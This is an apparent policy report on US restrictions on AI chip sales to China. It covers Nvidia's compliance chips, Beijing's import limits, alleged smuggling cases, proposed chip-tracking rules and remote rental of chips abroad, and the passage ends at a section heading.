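The French company Alcatel could take customers from American companies because it already made satellites of similar quality. No European, Japanese or Korean company sells AI chips comparable to Blackwell in large numbers. The main alternative is China's Huawei, whose output is still limited. A ban on Blackwell would therefore divert fewer sales to equivalent products than the satellite law did, at least at first. But the sales it did divert would mostly strengthen a company in the country the ban targets, rather than one in an allied country.

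A new supplier outside China would also find it harder to escape US rules than Alcatel did. Alcatel only had to replace American components, and it failed to replace all of them. An AI chip designed in Europe without American parts could still fall under the foreign direct product rule if TSMC made it with American machines.

The satellite law's effect on sales to allies is a poor guide to the chip ban, which would apply only to China and other countries of concern. S. 4456 would make exports elsewhere easier for trusted American companies. The satellite rules after 2014 are a better comparison because they were looser for most buyers but barred sales to China. BIS's own licence requirements could still delay sales to buyers outside China, but those requirements do not depend on the ban.

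The supply of AI chips looks more like that of 1990s computers than that of satellites. American companies dominated the computer market too, and buyers responded to the controls mainly by combining weaker machines. But the computer law was much milder than the proposed ban. It let a sale go ahead unless an agency objected, so its failure to withhold much computing power does not show that mandatory refusal would fail.

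The 1990s computer controls show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. The thresholds had to rise because ordinary office computers were about to exceed them. S. 4456 avoids most of that problem by exempting products that are not for data centres. Pressure to raise its thresholds would more likely come from Chinese data-centre chips catching up.

An 18-month term would also leave less time for new competitors to appear. Alcatel took about three years from the satellite law's start to offer its alternative, and another three to launch one. A company that began designing an AI chip when the ban took effect would probably have nothing to sell by the time the ban expired in mid-2028. Huawei, however, already sells AI chips and only needs to make more.

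## Weaker chips made for China, and China's own refusals to buy

Chinese companies that cannot buy a banned chip can usually buy a weaker one legally. Since 2022 Nvidia has designed several chips for these customers, each time slowing the feature that US rules measured and keeping the others as fast as it could. None of these designs stayed freely exportable for much longer than a year before BIS changed the rules. Since the summer of 2025, however, the Chinese government has often restricted sales more tightly than the US government has, and a US ban does little to reduce China's supply if Beijing would have blocked the purchases anyway.

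### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In August 2022 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's two best AI chips, according to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026). The October 2022 rule replaced this with a general test, under which a chip needed a licence only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The A100 exchanged exactly 600, so Nvidia cut the rate to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In the spring of 2023 it cut the H100's rate from 900 to 400 and called the new chip the H800.

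Both chips kept their full speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A company running a finished model on a few of them would have noticed little difference, but one training a large model on thousands would have lost some time waiting for data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. V3 still came close to the leading American models of late 2024.

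Nvidia does not publish sales figures for each chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for that year. A few months later, Nvidia said that China and the other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, or roughly $3 billion a quarter at the time. By then, BIS had closed the gap with its October 2023 rule, which dropped the test for link speed and required licences for the A800, the H800 and even the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

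### Slower arithmetic: the H20

The new rule limited arithmetic speed but not link bandwidth or memory, so Nvidia reversed its approach. The H20 has the same link bandwidth as the H100 (900 gigabytes a second) but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. It also has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80), and that memory is faster (4,000 gigabytes a second instead of 3,350).

How the H20, a chip made for China, compares with the H100 depends on the task. Suppose a company runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To generate one token for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 generates text faster. But the chip must first process the user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. At full rated speed, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes the H100 0.7 seconds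 and the H20 4.7 seconds. Training is also mostly arithmetic, so a laboratory would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, which was 12% of its data-centre revenue. At a typical price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, that is between 300,000 and 380,000 chips.

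### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could not get around it with a small redesign. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments. It sold no H20s to customers in China over the next quarter, but later reported about $650 million of unrestricted H20 sales elsewhere (Nvidia, 2025).

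The Trump administration reversed the ban that summer. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said late that month that no regulation had yet put the payment into effect. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s the following quarter if geopolitical issues were resolved.

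Washington had lifted its restriction on the H20, but Beijing had begun to impose its own. Nvidia shipped about $50 million of the chips. Large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition from Chinese chips, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. In all, the H20 licences brought in about $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion in the last quarter before the ban.

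AMD's sales suggest that Beijing's restriction was incomplete. AMD's chip for China, the MI308, had also needed a licence since April 2025, when the company warned that it might lose about $800 million on unsold stock. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China, several times what Nvidia earned from all its licensed H20 sales. AMD forecast only about $100 million in MI308 sales to China for the following quarter.

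### The H200: nothing removed

Nvidia had previously designed weaker chips to comply with export rules, but it did not have to weaken the H200, which Trump decided to allow in December 2025. BIS wrote its January 2026 rule to fit the existing chip.

| | A800 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale to China from | Late 2022 | Spring 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2026, under licence |
| What Nvidia slowed | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | 8-bit arithmetic, from 1,979 to 296 trillion operations a second | Nothing |
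| What the chip kept | The A100's arithmetic speed | The H100's speed on AI arithmetic | The H100's links, with faster memory | Everything |
| What stopped or limited sales | US rule of October 2023 | US rule of October 2023 | US licence requirement of April 2025, then Beijing | Beijing's import limits; Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November 2026 |
| Known orders or sales | About 100,000 ordered for 2023 | No figure from Nvidia | $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025; about $60 million under later licences | Under $0.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026; $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, for all licensed Hopper products |

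### What Nvidia sold in 2026

The US government began granting H200 licences in February 2026. It approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia earned no revenue from the licences at first. In its August filing, it said it had shipped only "a fraction" of what the licences allowed because the Chinese government was restricting sales. It had also written off $0.4 billion in H200 inventory and purchase commitments.

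H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $890 million. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China rose to $2.4 billion, still only about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Those sales have now stopped, although some accounts have presented them as the business Nvidia has left in China. Its remaining trade there is in chips that need no licence, such as gaming and workstation cards.

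If the whole amount was for H200s at a plausible $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia delivered 80,000 to 130,000 of them over the two quarters. That fits AsiaOne's report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The combined 8-bit speed of the delivered chips would equal that of 35,000 to 57,000 Blackwell B300s.

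Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. This much larger figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the same prices the chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, roughly five times all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue in the two quarters. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and Nvidia has described its licences as covering "small amounts". Some of the chips may be Nvidia's own stock, since it distributes many of its products from Hong Kong, and others may have come through intermediaries. The figure is decent evidence that Beijing was blocking a large volume of imports, but the chips should not count towards China's computing power.

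### Why the shipments stopped

Kress announced the halt on 17 November as interim chief executive, a role she took on after Huang resigned the week before. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement that shipments had already ended is stronger evidence of a halt than Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter, which included no licensed Hopper sales to China. The forecast alone is weak evidence because the one she gave in August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), also included no data-centre chips for China, and $2.4 billion of sales followed.

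Beijing's import limits are the most obvious explanation, since Nvidia had blamed them for weak sales in August. The trade was also much less profitable than Nvidia's other business because the company has had to absorb the 25% tariff on each H200. Nvidia normally keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If customs officials value the chip at its selling price, the tariff cuts that to about 50 cents. Nvidia expected to remain short of supply until at least early 2028, so it had little reason to put effort into a less profitable product.

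Nvidia may also have stopped the sales for political reasons. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) points to heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales after the revelations about Huang. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Sales could resume once the scandal fades if Nvidia stopped mainly to protect itself in Washington, but if it stopped because Beijing would not admit more chips, resuming them depends on Beijing.

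### How Beijing restricts the chips

China has relied on pressure, informal instructions and border controls rather than publishing a general ban on American AI chips. This makes its policy hard to follow from outside and easy to change.

China's pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's chips began soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. Members of Congress had proposed requiring tracking features in exported chips, and the Chinese government then publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but says the episode discouraged customers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

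The same month, Chinese antitrust officials issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its obligation to treat Chinese customers fairly by offering them weaker products, although US law required it to. China had imposed that obligation as a condition of approving Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox. If the officials confirm the finding, Nvidia could face penalties in China for selling chips weakened to comply with US rules.

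Proposed efficiency standards could have a similar effect. A Chinese agency has endorsed standards for chips in new and renovated data centres that measure computing performance per watt and relative to memory bandwidth. If the standards set minimum levels, the H20 would do badly on both measures. It draws about 400 watts and performs roughly a quarter as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H200, and it has far less arithmetic speed for its memory bandwidth. Both weaknesses result directly from how Nvidia designed the chip for the US rules.

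Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents the H200 could not enter the country. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. The chips were to be used for training, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Some had arrived by November, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

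### Beijing's motives

Chinese ministries did not comment on the import limits, so most of the evidence about their reasons is indirect. Reuters describes a reluctance to rely more on American technology. That would be understandable, since Washington barred the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months. A Chinese company that builds its data centres around an American chip risks being unable to buy the next one.

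Protecting Chinese chipmakers is a related aim, and it best explains the quota's terms. Chinese chips can already do much of the inference work, so keeping Nvidia out of inference guarantees them customers. They are further behind in training, so Beijing lets in some of the foreign chips it cannot yet replace. The concern about hidden vulnerabilities may be sincere, but it does not explain why Beijing would allow foreign chips for training and not inference, since a government worried mainly about security would hardly want suspect chips training its best models.

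Khawam suggests that Beijing was also holding out for a better chip. This fits 2025, when Beijing refused the H20 and was then offered the H200. It fits 2026 less well, because Beijing refused most of the H200s too, which suggests either that it was hoping for Blackwell or that bargaining was never its main purpose.

### What a US ban removes when Beijing also says no

The number of American chips that can legally enter China is limited by what Washington licenses or what Beijing admits, whichever is smaller. For the H200 in 2026, the US cap allowed nearly 900,000 chips by Khawam's estimate, while Beijing's reported ceiling was under 200,000. Washington could therefore have cut its cap by three-quarters without reducing the number of H200s that could legally enter China.

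If a future president licensed Blackwell chips and Beijing treated them as it has treated the H200, fewer than 200,000 would enter China. A statutory ban would therefore block at most that number, regardless of how many licences the president would otherwise have granted. If Beijing refused Blackwell chips altogether, the ban would not reduce legal trade.

But a Chinese quota on the number of chips can also make a US ban more effective per chip. Without a quota, a company that loses access to B300s can make up for it by ordering more H200s. If Chinese companies filled a quota of 200,000 chips with B300s, they would get as much computing power as 460,000 H200s provide. If a ban forced them to fill it with H200s instead, they would lose more than half of that computing power.

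Beijing would probably change its quota, however. If it has been limiting H200 imports partly to get a better offer, it might admit more H200s once a ban ruled out that offer for 18 months. But the defence bill's chip-tracking requirement could lead Beijing to admit fewer, since even the proposal of such features helped turn it against the H20.

Nvidia said in its August filing that it cannot offer a competitive data-centre product for wide sale in China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve, and that its absence has helped its competitors. The company has an interest in looser US rules, but by its own account they would not be enough to restore the market. This weakens the argument that American sales could keep China dependent on American technology.

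### Chinese companies still want the chips

Supporters of a ban can reply that demand in China persists despite Beijing's refusal. Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, particularly for training and in combination with Nvidia's software, according to AsiaOne. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised the chip during that year. Rising memory costs explain part of the increase, but buyers would not have paid so much for a chip they could easily replace. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, which US rules still barred.

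An order for much weaker products is the most striking sign of demand. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The list price was nearly $12,000 a card and over $35 billion in total, about 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in its best quarter of 2026.

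If the card qualifies for BIS's exclusion for products that are not for data centres, its TPP is below 4,800. Three million cards would then match the combined arithmetic speed of at most about 900,000 H200s or 400,000 B200s. Their slow links would limit them mostly to inference with smaller models. The three million figure counts orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could block the cards as it blocked most H200s.

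The ban proposed in S. 4456 would not stop such an order, because the bill exempts products that are not for data centres. Nvidia's current workstation cards use the Blackwell design, so Chinese companies could keep buying millions of Blackwell products while the law barred the data-centre versions.

Demand on this scale also means that Beijing's restrictions could end quickly. Chinese internet companies are losing time and money because of them, and officials moved from blocking the H200 at the border to approving limited purchases within about six months. If Chinese chipmakers fall behind their production plans, Beijing can admit more American chips without passing a law or announcing a change of policy. A statutory ban would matter most in that case, because it would keep Blackwell out when both the companies and their government wanted it.

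## Smuggling of banned chips

Chinese companies cannot legally obtain Blackwell data-centre chips to install in their own buildings, so those that want them must buy from smugglers. Typically, an exporter openly sells servers from the United States to a company in a third country, with paperwork that looks correct, and a later owner sends them on to China. American prosecutors have described shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but estimates of the total smuggled differ by a factor of ten or more.

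### How sellers lose sight of a server

Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers and the rest through distributors or server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply a network of small resellers around the world. A server may therefore pass through several sellers, and only the last one deals with the company that runs it.

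US export law applies to the goods wherever they are, so a Malaysian reseller breaks the law if it ships a restricted server to China without a licence. Nvidia and the server builder are liable only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the server. BIS does not let exporters avoid liability by staying ignorant, so they must ask questions when, for example, an order makes no sense for the customer's business. But if the buyer and its order look plausible, the exporter has little legal reason to follow the chips any further.

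BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority. The Justice Department may need another government to extradite the reseller's owner for trial, and investigators often need that government's help to see the company's records.

Malaysia and Singapore appear repeatedly in the court cases. Both have large data-centre industries, so a large order there is not suspicious in itself. The final buyers may be state-linked organisations or ordinary companies that hide behind shell companies, and some brokers exist mainly to supply them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but provide no means of detecting it.

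### What prosecutors have alleged

Four recent American cases give an idea of the sums involved:

| Defendants | Goods | Alleged value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles | Nvidia chips, including the H100 | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged in August 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
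| Three men linked to Super Micro | Servers with Nvidia chips | At least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025 | Indictment announced in March 2026 |
| The owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business | Servers with A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips | More than $300 million | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |

Only the Hao Global case rests on guilty pleas. The other three are accusations that prosecutors had yet to prove when they announced them.

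According to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) in *5G CATS*, the Earthmade servers allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. Some of that trade was in gaming cards, which S. 4456 would not cover.

In the Los Angeles case, the alleged exports began in October 2022, the month the controls started, and continued until July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed these schemes from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had left.

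The Super Micro case involves the largest sum and the most senior defendants, including an executive and another high-ranking employee. The Justice Department alleges that they sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

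### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that American officials were examining whether some had gone to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

An indictment of Shuwei Shao became public on 8 December 2026. It accuses him of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Shao heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company and works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

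The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) printed a photograph from the indictment that shows Shao at an American manufacturer's office in California in early January 2025, next to Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the three Super Micro defendants. The two cases may therefore concern overlapping networks, though the meeting does not prove a crime. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China denies the American allegation that a former Megaspeed executive had links to Chinese intelligence, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

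Megaspeed's purchases alone are weak evidence of smuggling, because for most of this period a company in Southeast Asia could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed could have bought the chips to serve Chinese companies without sending any to China, so prosecutors have to show that particular servers entered the country.

### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It draws on press reports, resellers' offers and other fragmentary evidence, and allows for unreported smuggling. The range is wide because unreported smuggling could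 be small or many times larger than reported smuggling.

In July 2025, people familiar with American investigations gave Bloomberg a much lower figure of roughly 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China in total. That figure probably reflects what investigators had traced, which would make it closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. Sellers were then asking about $490,000 for a server with eight B200s. If buyers had spent the full $1 billion on these servers, they would have received about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at the same rate. That is less than half the CNAS median for 2024. But a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit work, so 65,000 of them provide about as much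 computing power as 148,000 H100s, which brings the two estimates close together.

The court cases provide another check on these estimates. The alleged values in the table add up to about $1 billion over several years. At $40,000 each, that would buy at most 25,000 data-centre chips, and the actual number is lower because some of the money went on gaming cards. Prosecutors have brought charges over less than a fifth of a single year's smuggling if the CNAS median is right, but have found most of it if the lower figure given to Bloomberg is right. Nobody outside the trade knows which figure is closer, and every estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling officials detect.

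None of these figures covers 2026. Blackwell chips became more plentiful worldwide that year, which makes them easier for smugglers to obtain, but American enforcement also became more aggressive, which makes them harder to move. The 2025 rate is therefore a weak guide to the current one.

### What prices in China show

In mid-2025, an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China, about 50% more than in the United States. By late October 2026, the asking price for a Blackwell server there had passed 20 million yuan, or nearly $3 million, though the increase may partly reflect a better model and more expensive memory. Even if the American price had doubled since 2025, the Chinese asking price would have been more than four times as high.

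Part of this premium covers the risk and expense of smuggling. If smugglers could bring in as many servers as they liked, they would undercut one another until the premium covered only those costs. The 50% premium in 2025 is consistent with such a market, which suggests that smuggling was fairly easy then. A fourfold price is much harder to explain by cost and risk alone, so supply was probably well below what Chinese companies wanted by late 2026.

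High prices do not prove that few chips arrive, however, because demand for computing power grew quickly over the same period and could have raised prices even as smuggling increased. These are also asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. American enforcement was not the only cause of the scarcity, since H200 prices in China also rose sharply while Beijing was blocking most imports.

### Why a smuggled chip may be worth less than a legal one

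A smuggled chip is as fast as a legal one, but it costs more and is harder to keep running, so a given budget provides less computing power.

The most obvious drawback of smuggled chips is their higher price. At a 50% premium, a company's chip budget buys a third fewer chips, and at four times the American price it buys a quarter as many. The proportional loss is smaller for a whole data centre, because the building, electricity and staff cost the same either way. China's largest internet companies can afford the premium, but it is a greater obstacle for universities and start-ups.

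Smuggled chips have often arrived in small lots, so a laboratory that assembles a cluster from many deliveries may face long delays and end up with a mix of chip models. But the recent cases involve much larger deliveries. At $400,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought 8,000 to 10,000 chips in a few weeks, enough for several clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

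Nvidia does not service smuggled products, and said in 2025 that building data centres from them was a losing proposition, technically and economically. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, because it implies that smuggling does little harm. Chips seldom need replacing. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, which the owner could cover by keeping spares. In July 2025, Reuters also found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month.

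Very large clusters are the hardest to build without the manufacturer's help. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and problems with the chips or their memory caused more than half of the stops. Engineers who cannot call Nvidia or install its latest software fixes would probably lose more time to such failures. A cluster of this size also needs a lot of matching network equipment, and a site that uses tens of megawatts is hard to hide.

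Chinese laboratories may have used smuggled chips at a moderate scale. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the alleged smuggling scheme far-fetched. If the report is right, a laboratory with skilled engineers considered smuggled chips good enough for its most important work, and the lack of technical support made that work less convenient but did not prevent it.

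### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS is a small agency for the task. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025. That year, according to CNAS, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully meet the agency's needs, because BIS also works with outdated technology.

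More money would help most with inspections. Officers can visit only a small share of the data centres that use restricted chips, and they need an accurate list of what each one should contain. BIS's records show how many chips went to each buyer, but not how many most buyers still have. If BIS does not know that a data centre should still have 4,000 chips, an inspector who counts 3,000 has no reason to be suspicious.

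### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has proposed to make companies do more of this work. The negotiated defence bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version in June 2026. It shows how the system would work, though the negotiators may have changed its terms.

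Huizenga's version would require every advanced data-centre chip exported from the United States, or moved between or within foreign countries, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose from several:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all its chips;
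- location checks in which the chip answers signals from a server at a known place;
- any other method that gives significant confidence that the chip is where it should be.

The department could set stricter requirements for riskier countries or companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require everyone in the supply chain to report that information. The lack of such a record hampers BIS's inspectors.

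The bill would not direct the department to require a kill switch, changes to a chip's hardware, or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A smuggled chip would therefore keep running after it was detected. The department could waive the bill's requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on American companies and if foreign chips without such tracking were available in sufficient volume.

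The deadlines are long relative to the Blackwell ban. If the June timetable were kept and the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by July 2027, propose a rule by September and require the mechanisms by December. An 18-month ban starting the same day would end in June 2028, so tracking might be compulsory for only its last six months. Chips already abroad would apparently need no mechanism unless someone exported or transferred them again.

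In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises both the bill's deadlines and its inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice so that companies cannot remove evidence beforehand. In the Super Micro indictment, a company that knew inspectors were coming allegedly prepared replica servers for them.

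A change of wording between March and June may matter as much. The House committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as it is consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress. An administration that disliked tracking could therefore recommend weak verification and would not have to require anything stronger.

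In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's own products suggest that the basic technology is feasible.

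### How a chip can prove where it is

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. If a chip registered in Singapore consistently takes that long, its owner needs to explain why.

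Ordinary network delays make the check less precise. The operator must accept somewhat slow replies from compliant chips, and every extra millisecond of tolerance adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. Rajaraman and colleagues found in simulations that compliant chips' replies over ordinary 5G mobile networks varied by about 39 milliseconds, which makes the check almost useless for telling Malaysia from southern China. Their design puts a radio inside the chip's package and reduces the variation to 2.6 milliseconds. The design also disables the chip if it fails to renew a short-term permit. But under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the department would have no mandate to require either the new hardware or the shut-off.

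On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. Emerging cloud providers outside the United States must now use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are, and a new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The software combines server data with measurements of communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of Nvidia's output, since its recent quarterly revenue implies sales of well over a million chips.

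Data-centre operators run such software on their own machines and can disable or remove it. If one did, its machines would stop reporting to Nvidia, which should at least lead Nvidia to ask why. But Nvidia would then be investigating its own customers, and its statement in 2025 that it had found no diversion at Megaspeed is a reason for someone else to check as well.

### Which checks are practical within a year

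Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten ways to verify compliance that the government could introduce in about a year. These five illustrate the trade-offs:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of shipping and sales documents | Low | Sellers can forge documents, and resales are hard to follow |
| On-site inspections | High | Expensive, and they depend on accurate inventories |
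| Remote video inspections | Medium | An operator could stage or fake the video |
| Sudden requests to return a few randomly chosen chips | High | BIS would need a register of owners and staff abroad to receive the chips |
| Location checks based on delay | High | They do not work while a chip is in transit or in storage |

The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not tests. Location checks look like the best value. The firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That annual cost is about what sellers in China were asking for one to four Blackwell servers in late 2026.

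Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. A determined operator can distort the measurements, so Avellar and Grunewald would use them as an initial check and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors could also check a running chip's identity using its secret key, a test that a replica cannot pass.

Random returns would need no new technology. A data centre would have 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which is too little time to fetch them from China without risk if they had been smuggled there. One suggestion is to start in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

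### Would a statutory ban increase smuggling?

A ban on Blackwell sales would change little for smugglers when it took effect, because the buyers it would cover already have no legal supply.

A statutory ban could still increase smuggling by changing expectations. Chinese companies that have been waiting for Washington to approve Blackwell sales may turn to smugglers once Congress rules out approval for 18 months, and brokers can count on high prices for longer. The effect is probably modest, because computing power is worth more to an AI company now than later, and few would have gone short of chips in the hope of a policy change.

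If the president would otherwise have licensed Blackwell chips and Beijing had let them in, legal sales would have taken customers from the smugglers. In that case, the ban would keep the illegal trade larger by preventing those sales. Smuggled chips would replace part of the lost supply, but at late-2026 prices they would be a poor substitute for a large legal order.

The rest of the package could affect smuggling more than the ban itself. If the final act interrupted H200 licences, as S. 4456 would, some demand for those chips could move to the black market, though Nvidia's halt in November has already had much the same effect. The bill's exemption for trusted American companies would put more Blackwell chips in third countries, but under those companies' control. Compulsory tracking would discourage smuggling by making it riskier for resellers to let a server go missing.

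## Renting banned chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import a B200 can still use one in Malaysia by renting time on it from a data centre's owner and sending its work over the internet. Until 19 November 2026 such rentals were usually legal, and some of China's largest AI developers had come to depend on them. S. 4456, the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would not address them.

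### Why export rules missed rentals

Export rules apply when something crosses a border or changes hands. If an engineer in Beijing starts a training job on a rented chip in Malaysia, the chip does neither. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its earlier opinion that such rentals were not exports, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it.

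The chip's location makes little difference to what the customer gets. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a trained model with a trillion parameters to China in a little over two hours. Training data can be harder to move. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their luggage to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The drives held 4.8 petabytes, which would have taken more than a year to send at one gigabit per second.

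Chinese law also restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, so overseas data centers are better suited to training on public text and serving foreign users than to serving customers in China.

### Subsidiaries and landlords

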